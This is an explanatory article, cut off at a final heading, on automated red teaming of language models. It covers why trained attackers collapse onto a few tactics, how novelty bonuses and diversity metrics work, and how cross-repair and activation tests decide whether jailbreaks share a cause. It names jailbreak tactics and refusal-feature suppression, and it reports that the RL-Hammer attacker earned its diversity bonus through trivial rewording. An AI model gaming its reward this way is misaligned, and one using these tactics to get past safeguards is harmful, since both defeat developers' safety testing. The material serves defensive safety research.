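# Which notion of difference safety testing should reward when it searches for varied failures

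## How automated searches for failures work and why they repeat themselves

Automated red teaming uses software, usually a language model, to search for inputs that make another AI model misbehave. The name comes from security, where a "red team" plays the attacker to find the defenders' weaknesses. People still do much of this work by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so a developer that wants thousands of failures before a release has to generate most of them by machine. A failure may be a toxic reply, instructions for a crime, or an action that no user asked for. Developers count the failures to estimate how safe the model is, and retrain it on them so that it stops failing in those ways.

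When success is the only reward, these searches are known to settle on a few inputs that work and then keep producing variants of them. The common remedy is to also reward the search for finding inputs unlike those it already has. This requires a definition of "unlike" that a computer can calculate, which is hard to write because two messages with almost no words in common can exploit the same weakness, while two that differ by one sentence can exploit different ones.

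### The loop

The search runs in a cycle. An attacker, which is a language model or a search procedure, writes an input. The target, which is the model under test, answers it. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores the answer with either a yes/no verdict or a number between 0 and 1. The score is used to update the attacker, which then writes the next input. The share of inputs that the judge scores as failures is the attack success rate.

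OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a current automated search, built mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page, email or file that the target reads while doing a job for its user. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. In training, it earned a reward for each valid failure, while the models defending against it earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their original task. In scenarios outside its training, it made GPT-5.1 fail in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

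The usual way to update an attacker is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write and draws its output from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of texts that received above-average reward and lowers the probability of texts that received less. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for one popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The attacker writes a batch of inputs for one task. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each input's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. If 4 inputs out of 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These weights don't depend on what the inputs look like, so four rewordings of one trick get the same weights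 as four separate tricks.

Some attackers have no training step. One language model rewrites inputs, a second scores how close each came to success, and the search continues from the best ones. He and colleagues use two such searches, with around 250 attempts per task, to stress-test models they have already hardened.

### Why success alone narrows the search

Suppose an attacker starts by using two tactics equally often against a target. A role-play framing succeeds 60% of the time and a false claim of authority succeeds 50% of the time. Under a very simple update rule, each round's mix of tactics copies the mix among the previous round's successes. Out of 100 inputs in the first round, 30 role-play inputs and 25 authority inputs succeed, so role-play makes up 30/55, or 54.5%, of the second round. Each round multiplies the ratio of role-play to authority inputs by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so role-play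 accounts for 86% of the inputs after 10 rounds, 97% after 20 and about 99% after 25. By then the attacker has almost stopped trying false claims of authority, even though they would still succeed 50% of the time.

Researchers call this mode collapse, where the attacker converges on a few inputs or tactics that keep succeeding. The objective itself favours collapse, even without a crude update rule or too little exploration. An even mix of the two tactics scores 0.55 per input on average and pure role-play scores 0.60, so a perfect optimizer would use only role-play.

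Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version for training that follows the exact slope of the expected reward. Write *p* for the probability of an option and *a* for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. For any two options *i* and *j*,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

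In the example, the right-hand side starts at 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.05, and it stays positive however the mix changes. The formula also produces a rich-get-richer effect because it multiplies each option's advantage by that option's probability. If two tactics work equally well and the attacker's other inputs mostly fail, the tactic already used more often gets the larger boost, and its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even among equally good options. Their formula supports a slightly weaker claim, because once every remaining option earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the drift stops, leaving only the noise of random sampling. The distinction matters little for a real attacker, whose tactics never succeed at exactly equal rates. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tentatively reaches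 the same diagnosis by experiment.

Trained attackers do repeat themselves. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that 78% of one attacker's questions came to contain the same word. Tava (2026) found in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that attacks lost more than a third of their initial spread in each of three runs.

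Most training setups already contain a term that ought to help. It penalizes the attacker for drifting away from natural language, since otherwise the search may end in gibberish that happens to trip the target or the judge. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the language model from which it started. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this does to variety. With a penalty of weight β, the best possible attacker writes input *x* with probability

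$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where *R* is the reward and π_ref the reference model. Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. If the reference model favours neither tactic, the gap of 0.1 between role-play and authority gives a ratio of *e* to the power 0.1/β. At β = 0.1 role-play gets 73% of the inputs. At β = 0.02 it gets 99.3%. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low setting, the authority tactic has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that no option's probability ever reaches exactly zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is sound, but no test set is large enough to contain an input that rare.

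Even when two tactics succeed equally often, their rewards cancel out of the ratio, so the trained attacker keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had. If the reference model produces 19 role-play inputs for every authority input, so does the trained attacker, at any β. A heavier penalty does add some variety, but as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) observe in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, it does so by holding the attacker close to a model that may be poor at finding failures.

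### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues therefore add a reward for inputs that differ from earlier ones. Leaving out some details, their objective has a form that most later methods share:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) + \lambda N(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here *R(y)* is the judge's harm score for the target's answer *y*, and *N(x)* is the novelty of the input *x*, meaning its distance, by some chosen measure, from an archive of earlier finds. The weight λ sets how much novelty counts relative to harm, and the last term is the penalty for drifting from natural language. The full version also contains an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. This is a poor substitute for rewarding novelty, because an attacker can keep choosing at random among the same ten inputs.

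In the example, let the novelty of an input be the share of recent inputs that used the other tactic, and let λ be 0.2. At an even mix, a role-play input gets a reward of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70 and an authority input gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60, so role-play spreads and its bonus shrinks. When role-play reaches 75% of the inputs, both tactics get 0.65, and beyond that point authority gets the higher reward. Training therefore settles at three role-play inputs for every authority input instead of collapsing to role-play alone. If λ is 0.1 or below, the bonus never outweighs the gap in success rates, and training still collapses to role-play.

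All of this assumes that the measure distinguishes between the two tactics but not between rewordings of the same tactic. Suppose instead that it treats every rewording as new, and that the attacker has three wordings of the role-play framing, each making up a third of its inputs. Each wording earns 0.6 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.73, while an authority input, though entirely new, would earn 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. The attacker therefore abandons the authority tactic and still collects two-thirds of the maximum novelty bonus.

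This happens outside toy examples. He and colleagues discuss RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with bonuses for low word overlap and for distance between texts. Its developers reported that it earned the bonuses by changing letter case and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front, while its underlying strategy stayed the same.

When the novelty bonus is added to the harm score with a high weight, a strange input that never succeeds can score higher than a familiar one that usually does. He and colleagues multiply novelty by success instead, so an input that fails to break the target gets no novelty reward.

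Other work drops the bonus and changes the training objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to write each input with a probability proportional to its reward, and Sinha and colleagues get a similar result by dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs. With just two options, role-play and authority would end up in the ratio 6 to 5, which is much better than 99 to 1. But both methods still need a definition of difference. The attacker writes texts, so if every text counted separately, a tactic with ten times as many workable wordings would receive roughly ten times the probability. Dividing by frequency likewise requires someone to decide which texts are the same outcome.

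### The same measure as reward and as yardstick

Testers can make a measure of difference part of the reward during the search, or apply it afterwards to describe how varied the finished test set is. Hong and colleagues use word overlap and distance between texts for both purposes. Their attacker scores better on these measures than attackers trained without the diversity bonus, which is good evidence that the training worked as intended. It is much weaker evidence that the attacker found more weaknesses, because the attacker was trained to improve those same scores. A diversity score is more informative about the output of an attacker that wasn't trained to improve it.

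Even without that pressure, a good diversity score can be misleading. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker a wide range of goals, such as different kinds of unwanted content to elicit. The attacks scored well on traditional diversity metrics, but on closer inspection the researchers found that the attacker often relied on a fairly small set of tactics. They then designed a separate reward for style.

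Outcomes that the reward did not measure provide more convincing evidence. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the bonus favoured attacks unlike a reference set, and the successful attacks became less alike, as expected. The attacker also succeeded more often outside its training domain, which the bonus did not guarantee, though slightly less often within it. With some settings, including the best one found without the bonus, adding the bonus made training collapse.

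### What a repetitive test set costs

A repair covers, at best, the weaknesses that the search found and similar ones. A list of several thousand failures may consist entirely of examples of one defect, in which case a developer who retrains the model on that list may fix only that defect.

He and colleagues directly compared two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by running both against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. With the most successful method, 47.5% of injections worked against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on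 RL-Hammer's.

The test is small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already broke the unprotected model on them. The larger collection gave the weaker repair in three of four combinations of model and training method, but apart from the headline case the differences were only one or two tasks. The result is therefore decent evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily produce a better repair, but weak evidence that it produces a worse one. Repetition is the likely explanation according to He and colleagues, but they don't present it as proven, since the two attackers differ in other ways too.

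Repetition also distorts the attack success rate. If nine tenths of a test set use one trick, the rate mostly reflects how the target handles that trick, and it can drop sharply after a repair that fixes nothing else. *CoFiBreak* (2026) argues that near-duplicate attacks bias the evaluation and leave other failures underrepresented in the repair data. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, because GPT-Red's attacks were part of that model's training. The improvements OpenAI reports on separate benchmarks are a better guide to how far the repair extends.

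What testers want, then, is a bonus that pays for new weaknesses. No one can read a weakness off the text of an input, so every practical bonus measures something else in its place. Two failures can differ in:

- their wording, meaning the words and word sequences that the inputs share;
- their meaning, which software compares through embeddings: a trained encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts with similar content close together;
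- the style of the attack, such as role-play or false authority, and the category of harm that it aims at;
- what the target does in response, including the text it writes and any tools it uses;
- the target's activations, which are the numbers computed inside the model while it processes the input, and which a tester can read only with access to the model's internals;
- their relation to the search so far, meaning how often the search has visited similar cases and how well a model trained on those cases predicts the new one;
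- their response to repair, meaning whether a change to the target that stops one failure also stops the other.

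## How to tell whether two failures have the same cause

A bonus for new weaknesses is only as good as the rule for deciding when two failures come from the same one. The notion of cause that helps a developer is a practical one: a failure mechanism is the cause of a failure, identified by what repairs it or blocks it. There are three ways to test whether two failures share a mechanism:

- Repair one failure, for instance by retraining the target on it, and see whether the other disappears too.
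- Alter the target's activations while it answers, without retraining it, and see whether one alteration blocks both failures.
- Train a predictor to tell from the target's activations which attacks of one family will succeed, and see whether it also works on the other family.

The repair test comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is slow. The other two tests are quicker. Researchers have applied them to dozens of attack types, and the results seem to contradict each other.

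### Counting bugs by their fixes

Software testers faced this problem first. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of mutated inputs to another program and saves the ones that crash it. A single bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs, so fuzzers use rules of thumb to discard duplicates. AFL, a popular fuzzer, records every jump the program makes from one block of code to the next. It counts a crash as "unique" if the run contains a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks a jump that all earlier crashes had. Another rule condenses the most recent few functions that were active when the program crashed into a short code, called a stack hash, and treats crashes with the same code as duplicates.

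Both rules assume that similar crashes come from the same bug. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), nobody seemed to have tested this directly for stack hashes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues checked both rules against actual bug fixes. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming utility, and collected 57,142 inputs that crashed it. They then ran every input on 812 successive later versions. If an input stopped causing a crash at a certain version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version. Inputs that stopped causing crashes at the same version counted as the same bug.

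This only works if each fix repairs one thing. The researchers therefore read every change that had stopped a crash, found one that combined several repairs, and split it into five. A change can also hide a crash without removing the bug, so they compiled each version with tools that report memory errors even when the program keeps running.

Nine bugs accounted for all the inputs except about a hundred that still crashed the newest version or that the researchers couldn't explain. AFL's rule had counted 57,044 unique crashes, and stack hashing had counted 595. One bug had 362 different hashes. Different bugs could also share a hash, and about 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug. One rare bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no hash of its own, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have missed it.

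Whether crashes or bugs were counted also affected how the fuzzers compared. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, and the difference was highly statistically significant. It found only slightly more actual bugs, and that difference fell just short of significance. Comparing two automated attackers by their number of distinct-looking failures could exaggerate the difference between them in the same way.

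Fuzzing researchers still face this problem. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes how the usual rules both count single bugs as several and merge separate ones in firmware, the software built into devices. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses developers' patches as the ground truth for its grouping method, for the same reason as Klees and colleagues.

Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective. For ordinary software, fixes give a workable answer because they are usually narrow, such as a check on the length of an input. Nobody can repair a language model by editing one line. Retraining it on a few failures changes many of its weights at once, and the effect may spread to related failures, fail to reach them, or make the model refuse more of everything. A repair test on a language model therefore produces percentages, whereas the test on cxxfilt gave a yes or no.

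### Five example failures

An invented set of failures shows how the test works. The target is a chat assistant that should refuse to give dangerous instructions.

1. The attacker requests prohibited instructions on topic X inside a fictional framing, and the target supplies them.
2. The attacker uses the same framing and the same topic, but in entirely different words.
3. The attacker uses the same framing to ask about topic Y.
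4. The attacker makes the request of failure 1 without any framing, in a language that was rare in the target's safety training.
5. The target gives a harmless answer, and the judge wrongly scores it as harmful.

Failures 1, 2 and 3 have the same cause. In each, the target doesn't apply its safety training to requests inside a story. Failure 4 has a different cause, because the safety training barely covered the language used. Failure 5 was the judge's error, and the target's response was acceptable.

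A tester who doesn't know any of this could discover it by making five repairs. For each of failures 1 to 4, the tester retrains a fresh copy of the target on variants of that failure, with a refusal as the correct answer. For failure 5, the tester corrects the judge and leaves the target alone. The tester then runs each failure 100 times against each repaired system. The result is a cross-repair matrix, in which every cell gives the number of runs that still count as failures:

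| Repair built from | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 | Failure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 95 |
| Failure 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 76 | 95 |
| Failure 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 78 | 95 |
| Failure 3 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 77 | 95 |
| Failure 4 | 86 | 85 | 82 | 5 | 95 |
| Failure 5 (corrected judge) | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 2 |

Under one rule, two failures share a mechanism if the repair built from each one removes at least 80% of the other's successes. The repair built from failure 1 cuts failure 3's successes from 85 to 12, a reduction of 86%, and the repair built from failure 3 cuts failure 1's from 90 to 9, a reduction of 90%, so these two share a mechanism. The repair built from failure 1 removes only 5% of failure 4's successes, so those two don't. By this rule, the five failures have three mechanisms. With a 90% threshold, failure 3 would no longer be grouped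 with failures 1 and 2, and the count would be four.

The matrix lets testers check any measure of difference for two errors. A false split counts one mechanism as two, and a false merge counts two mechanisms as one. Of the ten pairs among the five failures, three share a mechanism and seven don't, so a measure can make up to three false splits and seven false merges. Sorting the first four failures by topic would falsely split failure 3 from failures 1 and 2, and falsely merge failure 4 with failures 1 and 2. In the cxxfilt experiment, the 362 hashes for one bug were false splits, and the rare bug without a hash of its own was falsely merged with another bug.

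When the measure sets a novelty bonus, a false merge is harder to detect later than a false split. A false split rewards the attacker for returning to a known weakness, which wastes part of the search and inflates the count of failures. The developer can still notice the duplicates later, when one repair removes them all. A false merge withholds the bonus from a new weakness. If the archive already holds failure 1 and the measure treats failure 4 as a copy of it, the attacker earns no bonus for finding failure 4 and may never return to it. In that case, no analysis of the finished test set will reveal that the weakness is missing.

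The matrix can also mislead. Suppose the tester trusts the judge and retrains the target on failure 5. The target learns to refuse that harmless request, the failure disappears, and the tester wrongly concludes that the fault was in the target. Any repair test therefore needs a second opinion on the judge's verdicts and a set of harmless requests that the repaired target should still answer. It also needs a control, such as a copy of the target retrained for just as long on unrelated material, because some attacks are so fragile that almost any change to the target stops them.

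The other obstacle is the amount of work, since the full matrix for 1,000 failures would require 1,000 repairs and a million cells. Some searches avoid this by repairing the target as they go, but most researchers who want to compare many attacks intervene on the activations instead.

### One intervention against many attacks

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether different kinds of jailbreak work the same way inside the model. They collected 26 types, including fictional characters, strict rules about style, requests hidden among harmless tasks, and gibberish optimized by a search algorithm. They then combined these with 352 harmful requests and tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024. The fullest results come from the four models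 that were easiest to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of activations for every word or word fragment. For each jailbreak type *j*, the researchers ran the same request with and without the jailbreak, recorded the activations *h* at the end of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged the difference over a set *D* of 282 requests:

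$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\right]$$

The vector describes how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state on average. The researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector, and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered jailbreaks of the other types. The results form a cross-intervention matrix like the cross-repair matrix above. All the attacks start at a success rate of 100%.

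Subtracting the vectors stopped nearly all the jailbreaks from working. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, no vector left more than 14% of the jailbreaks successful on average, and most left under 5%, while a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71%. Even the vector built from gibberish strings blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. Adding the vectors instead made the models answer harmful requests they had been refusing, far more often than adding a random vector did, so the vectors capture something that makes jailbreaks succeed. Ball and colleagues conclude that the different types of jailbreak probably share an internal mechanism.

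Individual results vary more than the averages. In Vicuna 7B, the vector from jailbreaks that used an amoral fictional persona blocked all 20 jailbreaks that hid the request among harmless tasks, but the vector from the hidden-request jailbreaks left 7 of the 20 persona jailbreaks working. Whether two failures count as sharing a cause can therefore depend on which one the tester repairs first. In Vicuna 13B, the random vector blocked 15 of the 20 jailbreaks that asked for an encyclopedia article but none of the 20 that forbade the usual phrases of refusal, so blocking an encyclopedia jailbreak is weak evidence of a shared cause.

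The experiment also produced real cases of failure 5. The automated judges gave one jailbreak type a success rate of 100% on Llama 3 8B, but the model had repeated the question without answering it. Ball and colleagues noticed this when they read the responses, and left that type out of the experiment.

To find out what the jailbreaks share, the researchers computed a second vector, the average difference in activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. This harmfulness vector roughly measures how strongly the model represents a prompt as harmful, and successful jailbreaks lowered that measure in most of the models. The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the blocking experiment. On average, the share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B, from 2% to 40% in Vicuna 7B, and from almost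 none to 30% in Qwen, so much of the blocking in these models had come from making them represent the requests as harmful again. In MPT, the share only rose from 5% to 7%, so either its jailbreaks have something else in common or the harmfulness vector was a poor measure for that model.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, reached a similar conclusion with a more precise intervention. They computed what they call the refusal feature, which is again the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then ran four attack methods against three models: an algorithm that appends optimized strings, an attacker model that rewrites requests, a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of templates written by people. All four shifted the models' activations against the refusal feature. Next, the researchers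 put the feature back to its usual level while leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h + \bar r$$

Here *r̂* is the direction of the refusal feature, the middle term removes the attacked prompt's component along that direction, and *r̄* is the average component of the same harmful requests along it without an attack. The repair effectively disabled all four methods in all three models without reducing the quality of the answers. Yu and colleagues call suppressing this feature a universal mechanism.

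### Predictors that fail on unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a predictor trained to detect success in some of them should also detect it in the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five open models. They recorded each model's activations at the last position of the prompt, before it began its answer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether the attack would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

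On new examples of familiar attack methods, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy mostly fell below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The probes carried over better for only one model, a Mistral model without safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the prompt.

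This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem, because attack methods differ greatly in how often they work. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe can therefore score well by detecting which method produced the prompt and predicting that method's usual result. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method, whether or not it worked through the same mechanism. Kirch and colleagues did show that their probes had detected more than the method used, since pushing the activations in the direction a probe associated with success made the models comply with plain harmful requests more often. But they also acknowledge that a universal feature could exist that their probes missed, so they use "universal" only for features simple enough for current probes to detect.

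### How both results can hold

A small calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose that the target computes a refusal signal *s* for every request and refuses when *s* is above 2. A harmful request starts at 5. A fictional framing of strength *f* lowers the signal, and so does a rare language of strength *g*, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = 5 - 4f - 4g$$

Failure 1 has *f* = 1 and *g* = 0, and failure 4 has *f* = 0 and *g* = 1. Both have a signal of 1, so the target complies with both. The three tests now give different answers.

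An intervention that adds 1.5 to the signal raises both failures to 2.5 and blocks them, which suggests a single mechanism. A repair that trains the target to resist fictional framing might reduce the framing's effect from 4 to 1. Failure 1 then has a signal of 4 and the target refuses it, but failure 4 stays at 1 and still works, so the repair test suggests two mechanisms. A predictor trained only on fictional framings could learn to use the signal, but it could equally well learn that attacks succeed when *f* is 0.75 or more, because the two rules agree on every training example. If it learns the rule about *f*, it will miss every success that comes from the rare language.

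Two attacks can suppress refusal in different ways, so a fix that restores refusal can stop both without showing that they have the same cause. This is especially true when the fix is a general push towards refusal. The added 1.5 also makes the model refuse a legitimate question that sounds alarming and has a signal of 1.

Ball and colleagues' vectors look at least partly like such a push. In most of their models, the jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one makes any request look more harmful. The researchers also measured how the subtraction affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 percentage points, but Qwen lost 16. Blocking was also closest to perfect in Qwen, so Qwen's matrix is poor evidence that the jailbreaks have one cause.

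One model, Llama 3.2 3B, appears in both studies. In Ball and colleagues' study, subtracting jailbreak vectors left between 9% and 18% of successful jailbreaks working, compared with 57% for a random vector. Kirch and colleagues' probes for the same model carried over poorly to unfamiliar methods. This evidence is limited, because Ball and colleagues could test only three jailbreak types on the model, with 50 examples in all, but it makes it less likely that the studies disagree only because they used different models. An earlier version of the vector study also supports this. It found that the shifts in activation formed a separate cluster for each jailbreak type, although a vector from one cluster blocked attacks from the others.

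Newer work has found that refusal, the shared end of the route, isn't as simple as a single signal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, and requests for things a chatbot can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, many of the directions were clearly different. On a cosine similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, they typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6, with several pairs close to 0.

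Adding any of the 11 directions to the model's activations made it refuse more harmful requests, and also more harmless ones at much the same rate. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing a direction was more informative. When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones. This is a reason to prefer intervention tests that remove a component over tests that add one, since adding any of these directions had much the same effect.

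Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran a removal test on a model's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals to reveal things about itself, such as its hidden instructions. Switching off the 250 internal features most associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about itself stayed at 100%. Switching off the features associated with self-reference cut refusals of questions about itself to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each figure rests on 10 to 20 prompts. In the test that produced the drop to 35%, the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and revealed little more than before.

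Khindkar and Povarova then asked whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared circuit. They favour separate circuits because the two sets of features begin to take effect at different depths in the model. But switching off the harmful-content features close to the output also weakened refusals of questions about the model itself, which is what a shared final stage would produce. They attribute this to late layers handling the wording of refusals, which is plausible, but the experiment had too few prompts to settle the question.

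### The number of mechanisms depends on the repair

Yu and colleagues went on to repair their models permanently, and the results show how much depends on the choice of repair. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from the model's activations during training and rewards the model for refusing harmful requests anyway, so that it learns to recognize them by other signs. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data without removing the feature. They then applied the four attack methods to each version. These are the attack success rates for Mistral 7B, in percent:

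| Repair | Optimized strings | Attacker model | Genetic algorithm | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 |

Ordinary refusal training stopped 79% of the successful attacks that used human templates but only 9% of those that used optimized strings. A tester who used this repair would conclude that the two kinds of attack have different causes. ReFAT stopped 91% and 74% respectively, which suggests that both exploit the same weakness. Neither conclusion is wrong. Some of the attacks that succeed after a repair may also be new, since methods that search for working prompts can find different ones once the model has changed.

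The attacks that still worked after ReFAT are relevant to failure 4. Yu and colleagues found that, in examples from Llama 3 8B, these prompts often made the model switch to another language, such as Italian, or to very colloquial English. They had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and suggest using more varied ones. Language therefore seems to be a separate weakness that even the most nearly universal repair doesn't fix, although the evidence is a handful of examples.

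The choice of repair also changes the count for the five example failures. A filter that blocks the exact wording of a prompt would stop failure 1 but not failure 2, which gives five mechanisms. Training against fiction about only one topic would stop failures 1 and 2 but not failure 3, which gives four. Training against fictional framings in general, as the example assumes, gives three. Restoring the refusal feature gives two if it also works in the rare language. Making the target refuse every request would be an absurd repair, but it would stop all five failures and so give them all the same cause. The number of mechanisms in a test set depends on the repair the developer has in mind, so a better measure wouldn't reveal one fixed number. A count of distinct failures means little unless the tester names the repair and shows that the target still answers harmless requests afterward.

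Even at a fixed level, failures don't always fall into neat groups, because many attacks combine several tactics. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed systems, that range from a single trick to elaborate combinations. Suppose a sixth failure uses both the fictional framing and the rare language. If it needs both to succeed, the repair for either failure 1 or failure 4 stops it, so it seems to share a cause with each of them, although they share none with each other. If either tactic is enough, neither repair stops it alone, and it looks like a new mechanism unless testers apply both repairs together.

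*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) suggests that this is common. It explains most of what each previously unseen attack does as a combination of a few earlier skills. If so, a tester could do better by counting skills than attacks. However, a skill describes what the attacker does, and two skills may exploit the same weakness in the target. The fictional personas and the gibberish strings appear to do this when the repair is to restore the refusal feature.

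The grouping can also change from one model to the next. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared how models were likely to begin their answers with and without an attack, using nine ways of transforming a prompt. In Gemma 4, 76% of the dangerous openings had not been among the likely candidates before the attack. In Qwen 3.8, the most common pattern, at 57%, was an opening that had already been a candidate but became dangerous only in the context of the attacked prompt. The study presents these as observable patterns, not causes, so they don't prove that the two models need different repairs. But they are a reason to repeat the repair test before using groups from one model on another.

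## Difference in wording

The simplest substitutes for the repair test count the words and phrases that texts share. Researchers developed these measures to evaluate translations and generated text, and later applied them to automated attackers.

### Counting shared phrases

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and a bigram is a run of two. Three harmless requests show how the counting works:

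- A: Lock the front door before dinner.
- B: Unlock the front door before dinner.
- C: Secure our main entrance ahead of supper.

Request A has five bigrams: "lock the", "the front", "front door", "door before" and "before dinner". Request B contains the last four of these, so the two share 80% of their bigrams even though they ask for opposite things. Request C asks for the same thing as A, but the two have no words in common, and therefore no bigrams.

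BLEU, a score originally meant for comparing machine translations with human ones, combines these counts for several lengths of phrase. For a text *x* and a set of reference texts, let *pₙ* be the share of *x*'s n-grams that also occur in a reference. The usual version goes up to four words:

$$\text{BLEU}(x) = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor *b* lowers the score of texts shorter than the references, and equals 1 in this example. Between A and B, the four shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.76. Between A and C, the score is 0.

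Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a measure of variety called Self-BLEU, partly to detect mode collapse in text generators. It compares each text in a set *S* with all the others and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\text{BLEU}(x,\ S \setminus \{x\})$$

A lower score means more variety. Distinct-n is simpler, and a higher score means more variety:

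$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

These are the scores for the three requests:

| Set | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Both measures rate A and C, which ask for the same thing, as the most varied pair possible.

Which generator looks more varied can also depend on the length of the phrases counted. When Zhu and colleagues counted phrases of up to two words, the generator TextGAN looked slightly more varied than another, SeqGAN, with Self-BLEU scores of 0.942 and 0.950. With phrases of up to five words, TextGAN looked far more repetitive, at 0.746 against 0.489.

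### Catching a collapsed attacker

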